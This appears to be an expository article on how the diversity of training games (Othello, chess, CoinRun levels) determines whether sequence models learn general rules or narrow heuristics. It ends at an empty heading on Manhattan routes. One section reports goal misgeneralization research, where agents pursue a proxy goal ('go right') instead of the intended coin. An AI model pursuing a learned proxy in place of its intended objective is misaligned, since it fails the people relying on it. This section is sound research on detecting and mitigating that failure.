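# How training-data diversity shapes whether sequence models learn general strategies or narrow heuristics

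## Game records as a test of what a model has learned

A sequence model is a neural network trained to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. In large language models, the best-known examples, the items are words and fragments of words. The same kind of network can train on records of board games, where the items are moves. After training on enough games, it will usually predict a legal move, even after a sequence of moves that nobody has played before.

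That success has two possible explanations. The network may have learned something equivalent to the rules, or it may have learned many regularities that hold in its training games but fail elsewhere. The variety of the training games and the size of the network both strongly affect which happens. Researchers often study this question in Othello and chess because they can tell the two explanations apart there.

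### Predicting the next move

Training starts by writing each game as a string of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, gave each of the 60 playable squares of an Othello board its own token, so that a whole game became a "sentence" of up to 60 words. They trained a transformer on these sentences and called it Othello-GPT. (A transformer is the network design behind most current language models; each of its predictions can draw on all the earlier tokens.)

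At every point in a game, the model outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The training program looks up the move the players made and computes −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that move. This value is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 4 bits for a probability of 1/16. The cross-entropy loss is the average of this value over all moves in all games. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps that each tend to lower the loss slightly.

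The model receives only strings of tokens, with no rules, no picture of the board and no reward for winning. Othello-GPT's weights began as random numbers, so it did not even start with the information that square C4 is next to square B4. Researchers leave this information out deliberately, so that if something like a board turns up inside the model, it must have come from training on the strings. Finding a board inside AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, would reveal little about what it had learned, because its board and rules are built in.

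### The two games

Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, two players take turns placing a disc of their own colour on an 8-by-8 board that starts with two black and two white discs in the middle. Black moves first. Each move must outflank at least one enemy disc, which means trapping a straight line of one or more enemy discs between the new disc and another of the mover's colour. All the trapped discs then flip to the mover's colour. A player who cannot outflank any disc misses the turn, and when neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

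Othello discs can change colour repeatedly during a game, so the colour on a given square depends on a long stretch of the record. A model given only the moves has to reconstruct the board from them.

In chess, a move is legal if it follows the piece's movement rules, does not land on a piece of the same colour, and does not leave the mover's own king under attack. Under the Laws of Chess of the international federation, FIDE (2022), two positions are the same only if the same player has the move, the same kinds of pieces stand on the same squares, and the possible moves are the same. Two boards can therefore look identical but be different positions, for example if the king has already moved in one of them and lost the right to castle. A move record lists the moves from the starting position onward. Human players write "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", but most of the experiments use a notation that gives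 the starting and ending squares, so the same moves become e2e4, e7e5, g1f3.

### Where the idea came from

Earlier work on chess transformers had looked mainly at how well they played. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) used move notation to test whether such a model keeps track of the board. They gave the model the opening moves of an unseen game and the starting square of the next move, such as f1. If a bishop is on f1, the next token must be a square it can reach. An answer of g1 suggests that the model has lost track of which kind of piece is on f1. An answer of g2, when the player's own pawn is there, suggests that it has lost track of the pawn.

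With 200,000 training games, the model's first choice of ending square was legal for 97.7% of 1,000 such prompts, up from 74.0% with 15,000 games. It matched the move the player made only 52.0% of the time. These scores measure different abilities, and in a game an experimenter can record both from the same output.

Then Toshniwal and colleagues prompted the model with a piece that could legally move but that the player had not moved. Accuracy fell to 91.9%. In 1,000 prompts, the model mistook the type of piece only 4 times, but it moved through a blocking piece 26 times and left its own king in check 49 times. The researchers suggested that the model may have "mimicked" the harder rules from its training games without learning them as a general procedure. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the second set of prompts was also harder. A third of them required king moves, compared with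 13% in the first set. But the concern was reasonable, and much of the later research addresses it.

Games suit this research because the experimenter knows the rules exactly, so a short program can check every move a model produces. Nobody can write down the full set of legal continuations for English prose. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) use legal moves to define soundness in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. Let *W*(*s*) be the set of legal continuations of a legal sequence *s*. A model is sound if, for every such *s* that has a continuation, the move it picks lies in *W*(*s*). Even a million passed tests do not establish soundness, because a single counterexample would refute it.

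Game records are also easy to produce in large numbers. A program that picks legal moves at random can generate as many games as anyone wants, and Li and colleagues generated 20 million for training. Researchers can also vary the rules. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines a game as a starting board, a validation rule that lists the legal moves, and an update rule that changes the board after each move. Changing any one of these creates a new game. In one variant the player flips only the two outermost trapped discs, and in another the trapped discs disappear.

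### Narrow heuristics and general strategies

A model could predict a legal Othello move at move 20 in two ways. It could use a table of how often each square comes up at each stage of the training games, without tracking the board. Or it could apply the rule that a move is legal if it outflanks a disc, which requires knowing what is on the squares.

The table is a narrow heuristic because it gives right answers in situations common in training and fails outside them. Outflanking is a general strategy, which stays right wherever the same rules apply. Real models can learn much better heuristics than this table, using conditions that depend on several recent moves. In ordinary games, a large enough collection of these may be very hard to distinguish from the outflanking rule.

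A model's loss does not show whether it has learned the rules or a set of heuristics. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that a training objective tells us little about how a model fulfils it. They also argue that shallow heuristics and general mechanisms can coexist in one network. There may therefore be no single answer to whether a given model has learned the rules. It could apply something like the outflanking rule in the middle of the board and a frequency table near the corners.

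### What "diverse" can mean

People describe a dataset as diverse for quite different reasons, and it matters which one they mean.

**Coverage of positions** is the share of possible situations that the data contains often enough to learn from. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, which trains decision-making programs on fixed records instead of live play, have a simple way to approximate it. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) counts the distinct pairs of a situation and an action taken in it, normalises the count, and measures the quality of the recorded play separately. In chess a literal count is not very informative, because most midgame positions occur only once in any collection. A model needs examples of each kind of situation that the rules treat differently, such as a king in check or a blocked rook.

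**Entropy of moves in a position** measures how evenly the recorded players spread their choices there. For a position *s* and possible moves *a*,

H(A|s) = −Σ p(a|s) log₂ p(a|s)

In Othello, for example, Black has four legal first moves: C4, D3, E6 and F5. Random play picks each with probability 1/4, so the entropy is −4 × (1/4) × log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. If a group of players chooses C4 seven times in ten and each of the others one time in ten, the entropy is 0.7 × 0.515 + 3 × 0.1 × 3.322, or about 1.36 bits. If a player always chooses C4, the entropy is 0 bits, and the record contains no sign that the other three squares are legal.

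Entropy is also the lowest average loss a predictor can reach. For that first move in random play, the minimum is 2 bits, and a model reaches it only by giving each legal square a probability of exactly 1/4. Chawla and colleagues base their score on this minimum. A model gets 1 for matching the true probabilities and 0 for giving every square and the pass equal probability.

Researchers can easily control the **range of player skill** when players have ratings. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) filtered a large collection of online chess games by maximum player rating, with cutoffs of 1000, 1300 and 1500. The broadest kind of diversity is the **number of levels, rules or games**, such as several Othello variants or many levels of a video game in the same training set. The literature often calls this task diversity.

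These quantities can change independently, and sometimes in opposite directions. When Zhang and colleagues raised the rating cap, they let in a wider range of players, yet the average entropy of the moves fell, presumably because better players agree more often. They could measure this only in positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which excludes most of the midgame. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) contrasts a fully random player, which tries every action but only in the states that random play reaches, with a fully deterministic player, which takes one action in each state but may reach states that random play almost never finds. Adding more games by the same players raises coverage but leaves the entropy and the range of skill about unchanged.

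More coverage is not always more useful than better play. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) studied programs that learn industrial scheduling from recorded solutions, and found that performance depended on the coverage of those solutions, not their quality. The paper's explanation relies on special features of scheduling, such as a reward at every step that exactly matches the goal. But a next-move predictor gets no reward and learns only to copy, so the value of random games depends on whether the aim is legal play or good play.

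### Testing inside and outside the training distribution

Experimenters usually test a trained model on held-out games, which they set aside from the collection before training. This detects a model that has merely memorised its training games, but not one that relies on a narrow heuristic. The held-out games come from the same players, with the same habits, so whatever was usually true in the training games is usually true in these as well.

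An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses situations from a different distribution than the training data. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) ran a strict version in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They started with about 528 million chess positions and removed every one in which a side had more pieces of some type than it starts with, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested their model on positions of the kind they had removed. Unlike Othello-GPT, the model receives the position directly and outputs a move, so it does not have to reconstruct the board.

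On ordinary test positions, all of the model's moves were legal. The share fell to 97.2% with extra pieces on the board, and to 90.2% on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights. Its quality of play fell much more. It chose the top move of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, in 56.3% of ordinary positions and 30.5% of those with extra pieces. Mészáros and colleagues therefore score "rule extrapolation" and "strategy adaptation" separately, which seems right because a model can still follow the rules in unfamiliar positions while choosing worse moves.

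Models trained only on move records can do well on held-out games but much worse in games unlike their training data. Balogh and Jelasity found that models trained on their largest collections chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on held-out games. They then had one of these models, trained on 16 million human games, play against an opponent that made random legal moves. The model made at least one illegal move in 10.7% of games that began with openings from the training data. After random openings of 10, 20 and 30 moves per side, it did so in 24.4%, 36.0% and 49.5% of games, respectively.

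Part of the difference from the held-out score arises because one score counts moves and the other counts whole games. A model that errs on average once in 400 moves will make at least one error in about one of every six 75-move games. This does not explain the rise from 10.7% to 49.5%.

Whether a position is out of distribution depends on the training set. Random openings are unusual for a model trained on human games but ordinary for one trained on random play, so comparing the two models on random positions favours the second. Random play gives every reachable position some probability, however small, so no legal position is strictly out of distribution for a model trained on it.

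### Looking inside with probes

All of these tests use the model's outputs. A probe uses its activations, the numbers the network computes internally on the way to its prediction. The probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from those numbers while the network stays fixed. For Othello, the fact might be whether square E6 is empty, black or white. For chess, Balogh and Jelasity use 13 options per square, one for empty and twelve for the six types of piece in two colours. The experimenter trains the probe on some positions and checks it on others. If it predicts the board accurately, the activations contain the board in some form.

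A probe's accuracy on a trained network should be compared with its accuracy on an untrained one, because even random weights preserve some information about the moves. Li and colleagues found that a probe on an untrained Othello network misclassified only about a quarter of the squares, while always answering "empty" would get roughly half of them wrong.

An accurate probe also doesn't show that the network uses the board the probe finds. Balogh and Jelasity tested this on the same model trained on human games, using an opponent that picked moves to make the probe's reading as wrong as possible. Only 19% of the illegal moves the model played in response would have been legal on the probe's board. In the other 81% of cases, the model's activations contained the information needed to reject the move.

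## Why narrow data leaves the rules undetermined

The chess model trained on human games played illegal moves even when its activations contained the information needed to reject them. Training did little to make the model use that information, because the loss depends only on predictions in positions from the training games, and a model can predict expert games very well with the rules slightly wrong.

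### What the loss leaves open

Let D(s) be the probability that a sequence of moves *s* comes up in the source of the training games. Let p(a|s) be the probability that the players then choose move *a*, and q(a|s) the probability that the model gives to it. The expected cross-entropy loss is

L(q) = Σₛ D(s) × [ H(p(·|s)) + KL(p(·|s) ‖ q(·|s)) ]

H is the entropy of the players' choices, which the model cannot change. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₐ p(a|s) ln( p(a|s) / q(a|s) ). It is the extra loss from predicting with *q* instead of *p*, and it is zero only when the two match. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

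Every term in the sum is multiplied by D(s), so the model's predictions do not affect the loss where D(s) is zero. Two models can therefore both reach the lowest possible loss and do equally well on held-out games, even if only one of them plays legally after an opening that no player in the collection would choose.

*Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (2024) makes the argument with a toy language whose strings are some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, such as aabb. Two rules define it: the counts match, and no *a* follows a *b*. Because a prompt that begins "ba" has probability zero in this language, two models with perfect test loss can continue it differently. For example, one may even up the counts while the other ignores them. The training distribution is guaranteed to determine a model's behaviour only if every finite prefix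 has a nonzero probability. Random play meets this condition for all legal games, but expert play falls far short of it.

Real training uses a finite sample, so the gaps are much larger than the formula suggests. Networks still handle most positions that are missing from the sample, because the same weights produce predictions everywhere. In practice, predictions outside the data therefore depend on the kinds of function that training tends to find.

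### Illegal moves and bad moves

In expert games, illegal moves never occur and terrible legal moves almost never do. Balogh and Jelasity argue that a model trained to predict the next token of such games therefore cannot distinguish the two.

A rough calculation shows how weak the signal is. Suppose strong players in some position choose a certain legal blunder once in 10,000 times. If a model gives that move a probability of one in a million, as if it were illegal, this raises its expected loss by about 0.0004 nats each time the position comes up. If the players instead choose at random among 30 legal moves, giving the move the same one-in-a-million probability raises the expected loss by about 0.3 nats, nearly 900 times as much.

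A model can infer some rules from expert games by comparing positions. A rook that can capture an undefended queen usually does so when the path is clear and never does so when a pawn stands in between, so expert games contain plenty of evidence that rooks cannot jump. They contain little evidence for rules that forbid only moves good players would avoid anyway, such as moving the king up the board into an attack in the middlegame.

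Balogh and Jelasity also tried to remove the ambiguity. They trained some models on a target that spreads probability evenly over all legal moves, instead of on the one recorded move, so that the target depends on whether a move is legal and not on how good it is. These models were not sound either, and many failed once a game ran longer than any in training.

In *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data*, Fauber (2024) fine-tuned (further trained) two small language models, with 28 million and 125 million parameters, on between 1,000 and 1,000,000 chess examples, mostly from the games of famous masters. Each example listed the pieces on the board and gave White's move as the answer. Fauber tested the models on 1,000 problems in which White can give check or mate in one move. After 1,000 or 10,000 examples, the larger model mostly proposed illegal moves to give check or mate, sometimes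 with pieces that were not on the board. Fauber concluded that the aim of chess was easier to learn than its rules.

The prompt had stated that checkmate was the goal, so Fauber repeated the training without that sentence. The results were about the same. The share of answers that were legal rose from 16% with 1,000 examples to 60% with a million, and the share of answers that were legal and also gave check or mate rose from 1% to 12%. The models had evidently learned the preference for checks from the games.

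It is doubtful that this amounts to learning the aim of the game. An illegal move cannot give mate, so the count presumably relies on the signs that chess notation adds to moves, a plus for check and a hash for mate. Writing one of these signs in a position full of attacking pieces requires much less than knowing the aim of the game.

After training on a million examples, Fauber's larger model nearly always proposed a legal move in held-out positions from the same collection, but did so in only about 60% of the problems. The collection contained 10 million examples but only about 80,000 distinct pairs of position and move, so most of the held-out positions had probably appeared in training too. The near-perfect score may therefore reflect memorization more than knowledge of the rules.

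### A factor of two thousand

An invented example shows how much the choice of games can change the reward for learning a rule. Take a shortcut that gives the same predictions as the true rule in nearly every position. Suppose they disagree on 1 position in 100,000 of an expert collection and on 2 in 100 of a random one. Suppose also that each disagreement costs the shortcut 5 nats, meaning that it gives the recorded move a probability about 150 times lower than the rule does. Replacing the shortcut with the rule then lowers the average loss by

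- 0.00001 × 5 = 0.00005 nats per move on the expert games
- 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 nats per move on the random games

The second gain is 2,000 times the first. A drop of 0.00005 nats would be invisible on an ordinary plot of the training loss.

A shortcut that wrongly rules out a legal move typically incurs a loss of 5 nats when someone plays that move. A shortcut that wrongly allows an illegal move incurs a much smaller loss, because nobody ever plays the move and the loss comes only from the probability wasted on it. If the shortcut puts 10% on illegal moves, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1 nats, and the gain from learning the rule on expert games falls to about a millionth of a nat per move. Next-move training therefore penalizes overly permissive shortcuts less than overly restrictive ones, and the permissive ones are those that produce illegal moves.

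The total gain also grows with the number of moves, so more expert games could in principle make up for their narrowness. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn this into a prediction of when a network will switch. They treat learning as compression. The cost of a solution is the length of its description plus *N*, the number of training examples, times its excess loss per example. A shortcut with a short description wins while *N* is small, and the rule takes over when

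N × (gain per example) > (extra description length of the rule)

If the rule in the invented example takes 10,000 nats more to describe than the shortcut, the switch from the shortcut to the rule comes after 100,000 random moves or 200 million expert moves. Large chess collections contain more than 200 million moves, but if the shortcut and the rule never disagree in the source of the games, the gain is zero and no amount of data will produce the switch.

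Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. The shape of the digit determined the answer, and its colour was an easier but less reliable clue. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, and those trained on more switched to shape. When the researchers made colour less reliable, the switch happened with fewer images. Across all their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

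This is good evidence that the trade-off exists, though the theory's success depends partly on how it measures complexity. The researchers estimated a solution's description length from how quickly a network learns it when no other clue is available. "Simple" therefore means "quick for this kind of network to learn", and the theory does not explain why some solutions are quick to learn. The actual networks also switched gradually between clues, using both for a period.

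In a second set of experiments, more data made the networks generalise worse. Each image carried a small watermark that was highly predictive in training but useless elsewhere, and learning the watermarks took a lot of memorising. Networks trained on a moderate number of images relied on the digit's shape, while those trained on many relied on the watermarks. Expert games may contain similar clues, such as the habits of particular players. These clues help predict the next move, so adding more games of the same kind can reward a model for learning them.

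### Why training tends to find the shortcut first

Trained networks tend to end up with simple functions, which is called simplicity bias. Part of the evidence for it is the order in which networks learn. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) reviews experiments in which networks first learn differences between the averages of classes, then correlations between pairs of features, and only later more complicated statistics. Language models also learn simple statistics first. Very early in training, their predictions follow the overall frequency of each word, and they soon learn which word tends to follow which. In Othello, the equivalent of word frequencies would be a table of how often each square comes up.

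Frequency matters as well as simplicity. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) reports that a language model's loss falls sooner on common material than on rare material. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, derive an exact ranking for a simple case, a network with limited room that learns a mixture of linear prediction tasks. Each feature has a utility:

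utility = (frequency of the task) × (variance in that task that the feature explains)

The best network with room for *N* features keeps the *N* with the highest utility. A feature that explains half the variance of a task seen 1% of the time has a utility of 0.005. It ranks below a feature that explains 1% of the variance of a task seen 90% of the time, which has a utility of 0.009. A condition that affects legality in 1 expert position in 100,000 would rank very low.

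The effect on training time is less certain. One common argument is that a pattern contributes to the gradient (the signal used to adjust each weight) in proportion to its frequency, so a pattern 2,000 times rarer takes 2,000 times as long to learn. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that this holds only for plain stochastic gradient descent. Most transformers train with methods such as Adam, which rescale each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. Huang and colleagues used Adam in their 32-task test, and narrow networks still did badly on the rare tasks. Rare patterns therefore still seem to rank behind common ones, even if the exact timing does not hold.

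Simplicity bias can favour the general rule, which is one reason it does not fully explain why models learn shortcuts. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) describes research in which transformers learned the shortest program that fitted their training data, in a small programming language designed to match what transformers can compute. The outflanking rule in Othello is short, while a set of heuristics that covers every random game may be very long, so the rule could be the simplest solution that fits varied enough data.

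However, a rule that is short in English may be hard for a transformer to learn. The same paper cites a result by Hahn and Rofin that transformers have trouble learning sensitive functions, whose output can flip when one item of the input changes. The legality of an Othello move can depend on the colour of a single disc, so transformers probably have this difficulty with Othello to some degree.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from simplicity. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* suggests that networks may merely favour patterns that occur often, and that simple patterns happen to be common in the data people collect. According to *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), the simplicity bias also depends heavily on the activation function (the operation applied to each unit's output) and suits real data only on average. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized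 Units* (2026) lists accounts in which the order of learning depends on more than frequency, including one in which broad training supplies the components of a narrow skill. If that account is right, varied games could help a model learn a rule even when few of them test the rule directly.

The argument about narrow data may not depend much on which of these accounts is correct. The rule and the shortcut have nearly the same loss on such data, so which one the model learns will depend on whatever other biases training has.

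### The coin at the end of the level

In the best-known demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play the video game CoinRun. The character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program to earn more reward, rather than by copying records. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level.

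The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In one test, agents could pass through the end wall, and all 114 times an agent reached it, the agent kept moving right and passed through. The agents seem to have learned to move right, which had worked in every training level.

The agents did collect some of the moved coins, but mostly by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. When the trained agent missed the coin, it kept going.

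A program generated the training levels, so their layouts varied endlessly. This taught the agents to deal with new obstacles but gave them no evidence about whether the goal was "get the coin" or "go right". When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents went for the coin far more often, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (2022) reports that placing coins randomly within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to learn to collect them anywhere.

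The threshold is not always two per cent. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied three maze games, varying the share of levels that distinguish the true goal from a substitute. In one game, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, so the substitute goal is to reach that corner. With ordinary training, agents pursued the substitute until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total in two games and about 1% in the third.

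They also proved a result similar to the chess calculation. If the reward is scaled so that each level is worth between 0 and 1, and α is the share of distinguishing levels, an agent that always pursues the substitute loses at most α on average. Such an agent is therefore a possible result of training that stops within ε of the best possible score, provided α is no larger than ε. The theorem does not show that training will produce this agent, which again depends on what the network learns easily.

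Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tried training methods that replay the levels where the agent seems to fall furthest short of the best possible score. In the game with cheese in the corner, all of these methods worked when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the underlying mix, whereas ordinary training had needed about 10%. They worked largely because they showed the agent distinguishing levels more often. The researchers also tried much longer ordinary training in the game with the 1% threshold, but it made the agent only slightly more robust.

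CoinRun is only an analogy for models that learn by copying game records, but in both cases variety helps when it breaks the link between the shortcut and the right answer. A million more expert games with new openings may still leave a chess model relying on its shortcut, as new obstacles did with the CoinRun agents.

### Random play is narrow too

Random chess games reach many legal positions far too rarely for a model to learn from them. With 20 legal moves at each turn, any particular sequence of ten moves comes up about once in 10 trillion games. This rarity hardly affects learning how a rook moves, because that rule applies everywhere, but it does affect learning about situations that arise only after both sides have played well for a long time.

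*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) measured such a gap in programs written by a language model rather than in trained sequence models. The language model writes code that implements a game's rules, and a checker accepts the code if it reproduces a sample of random games without error. A search program then uses the code to plan its moves.

The main test was a small chess-like game on a 5-by-5 board, in which capturing the enemy general wins and play stops after 100 moves. When the search program played against itself, 43% of games reached the limit, compared with 3% of random games. Aguilar Martín added a rule that the side with more pieces wins at the limit. The rule decided 2.5% of random games and about half of the games between competent players.

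If a rule comes up in a fraction *r* of random games, a sample of *N* games misses it entirely with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. For a rule that comes up in 2.5% of games, a sample of 40 games misses it about 36% of the time. When the sample misses the rule, code with the rule and code without it agree on every game in the sample, so they fit it equally well by any measure.

Code without the rule could pass the check perfectly, and it matched the true game in at least 98% of the positions its own search visited, but it still lost more often. Against an opponent using the true rules, a player using a hand-written version of the incomplete rules scored 40.4% over 2,400 games, while a player with the extra rule scored 49.5%. The incomplete versions that the language model wrote, and that passed the check, scored 34.5%.

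Random play can miss something that decides games between good players, but the study does not show that this is common. Aguilar Martín had to look for a suitable game, and in Connect Four, every rule tested that strongly affected competent play also came up in at least 12% of random games. The size of the gap in the chess-like game is uncertain too, because a second measurement found that 27.5% of competent games and 6.7% of random games reached the limit.

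The missing rule also concerned who wins, not which moves are legal, so a sequence model trained to continue random games would not need it. In ordinary chess and Othello, most of the rules about legal moves come up constantly in random games, so what those games leave out is probably a much bigger problem for learning to play well than for learning to play legally.

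## Random and purposeful sequences in Othello and city routes

If that is right, a model trained on random games should learn which moves are legal more easily than one trained on expert games. Two early studies compared models trained on random and purposeful sequences. Li and colleagues used Othello games. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) put the same Othello models through harder tests and added taxi routes through Manhattan. In both studies, the models trained on random sequences broke the rules far less often. But the random datasets were also much larger, and later work has changed the interpretation of some of the results.

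### Othello-GPT's two collections

Li and colleagues trained one copy of Othello-GPT on championship games and another on their 20 million random games. The championship games came from two websites, one with 7,605 games and the other with 132,921. Li and colleagues used 80% of these games (about 112,000) for training. Both copies had the same design, with 8 layers and a vector of 512 numbers for each move at each layer.

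The researchers tested each copy on every partial game in a held-out set, checking whether its top choice for the next move was legal. The championship model chose an illegal move 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the random-play model and 93.29% for an untrained network.

The random-play model might have memorised its games. To check, Li and colleagues trained another model on 20 million random games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, which removes a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate on unseen sequences was still only 0.02%. This rules out a lookup table of whole games but not a large collection of narrow heuristics about positions, which is closer to what later studies of the network's circuits suggest. As Li and colleagues point out, different orders of moves can also lead to the same board, so some of the test boards may have appeared in training through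 other openings.

The 0.01% figure covers only the model's top choice. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that the random-play model gives to illegal moves. Averaged over 1,000 games, this probability stayed low but grew as the game went on, reaching 7.1% at move 58. Sampling moves in proportion to their probabilities will therefore produce more illegal moves than always taking the top choice, especially near the end of the game.

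Li and colleagues also used probes to read the board from each network. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, misread 23.6% of squares in the championship model and 20.4% in the random-play model, even at the best layer. Probes with an extra layer of computation misread only 9.4% and 1.7%, or about six squares and one square per board. Both rates are well below the untrained network's 25%, so even the championship model contained a lot of information about the board.

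The researchers then tested whether the random-play model used this board. They adjusted its activations until the probe read one square differently, let the network finish its computation, and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

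Repeating this for every square gives a map of the squares that affect a prediction. In the random-play model, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. In the championship model, many other squares mattered too, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that it had learned to choose strategically good moves. That may be right, but the method depends on the probe, which misclassifies about six squares of the championship model's board, so some of the extra squares could be noise.

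### High accuracy without a board

Vafa and colleagues argued that next-move accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model has learned the rules, and they used a simple game, cumulative Connect-4, to show why. The board has seven columns, each with room for *n* discs. Two players take turns dropping a disc into any column that isn't full. They play until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The state of the game is just the number of discs in each column.

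A model that gives every column a probability of 1/7 at every move can make an illegal move only when at least one column is full. If *n* is 1,000, each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, and no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of the possible states. The model will therefore almost always make a legal move, although it contains no information about the board.

This happens because different states can allow exactly the same next moves. If a column holds 1,000 discs, players can add another whether it contains 10 or 990. The difference shows only after ten more discs, when the second column is full, so a test must use long continuations to find out whether a model tracks the count.

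### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues designed two tests that do this. **Compression** checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. **Distinction** checks whether it tells two histories apart when they lead to different states. (A history is the list of moves so far.)

For a state *q*, let Lᵂ(q) be the set of legal continuations of any length. For a history *s*, let Lᵐ(s) be the set of continuations in which the model gives every move a probability above a threshold ε, which was 0.01 in the main tests.

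Suppose histories s₁ and s₂ lead to states q₁ and q₂. The true boundary, Bᵂ(q₁, q₂), contains every continuation that is legal from q₁ but whose last move is illegal from q₂. The model's boundary, Bᵐ(s₁, s₂), contains every continuation that the model allows after s₁ but whose last move it rejects after s₂. The two scores are

boundary recall = |Bᵂ(q₁, q₂) ∩ (Lᵐ(s₁) \ Lᵐ(s₂))| / |Bᵂ(q₁, q₂)|

boundary precision = |Bᵐ(s₁, s₂) ∩ (Lᵂ(q₁) \ Lᵂ(q₂))| / |Bᵐ(s₁, s₂)|

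The vertical bars count the members of a set, and the backslash means "but not in". Recall is the share of the real differences between the two states that the model reproduces. Precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

For example, a small version of cumulative Connect-4 might have two columns that hold two discs each. One history is a single disc in column 1, and the other is a single disc in column 2. The true boundary contains the continuations 22, 122 and 212, which all fit after the first history but overfill column 2 on their last move after the second. Suppose a model correctly allows 22 after the first history only, wrongly allows 11 after the first history only, and otherwise treats the two histories the same. Its boundary then contains 22 and 11. It includes one of the three true continuations, so its recall is 1/3, and one of its two continuations is correct,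 so its precision is 1/2.

For compression, the two histories lead to the same state, as 12 and 21 do here. Recall is undefined because there are no real differences to reproduce. Any difference the model makes between the histories is an error, so precision is 1 if it makes none and 0 otherwise.

Checking every continuation would take far too long, so to test compression, the researchers sampled 30 complete continuations from the model after one history and checked whether the model also allowed them after the other history. The pair of histories failed if even one move fell below the threshold.

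### The Othello models under harder tests

Vafa and colleagues ran these tests on the two models that Li and colleagues had trained:

| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model trained on random games did nearly as well as the true rules would. The model trained on championship games scored no better on compression than an untrained network, even though about 95% of its top predictions were legal moves.

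A score of 0.00 shows that the championship model is inconsistent but gives little indication of how inconsistent, because the compression test is extremely strict. Each pair is tested on 30 continuations of 50 moves, or 1,500 moves in total. If each move independently had a 0.3% chance of falling on the wrong side of the threshold, only about 1% of pairs would pass.

The threshold also favours models trained on random play. Random players choose every legal move equally often, so an accurate model of their games gives each legal move a probability well above 1%. An accurate model of championship games should give terrible moves much less than 1%, and the distinction test then counts those moves as rejected. Part of the recall gap between 0.27 and 1.00 may therefore come from the championship model correctly predicting what experts avoid. Balogh and Jelasity call the threshold ad hoc and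 designed their own adversarial test partly to avoid it.

The detour test does not need a threshold. The model plays out a game by always choosing its top move, but with some probability the experimenter replaces that move with another legal one. The score is the share of games in which the model never makes an illegal move:

| Share of moves replaced at random | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
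| Championship model | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Random-play model | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

At a detour rate of 1%, a 60-move game has about a 45% chance of containing at least one detour. Since 34% of the championship model's games failed at that rate, roughly three in four games with a detour went on to contain an illegal move. The results were much the same when the experimenters chose the replacement move to which the model assigned the lowest probability. At a detour rate of 10%, only 1% of the championship model's games stayed legal, compared with 99% of the random-play model's.

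The championship model's perfect score without detours is hard to reconcile with its 5.17% error rate on human games. This is likely because a model that always plays its top move from the same starting position repeats the same game, so the perfect score may come from only a few different games.

This is the clearest evidence from Othello that the championship model depended on the habits of the players whose games it was trained on. After one move that no expert would make, it often failed to continue with legal moves. But this test favours the random-play model, as do other tests that use random moves.

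### Routes through Manhattan

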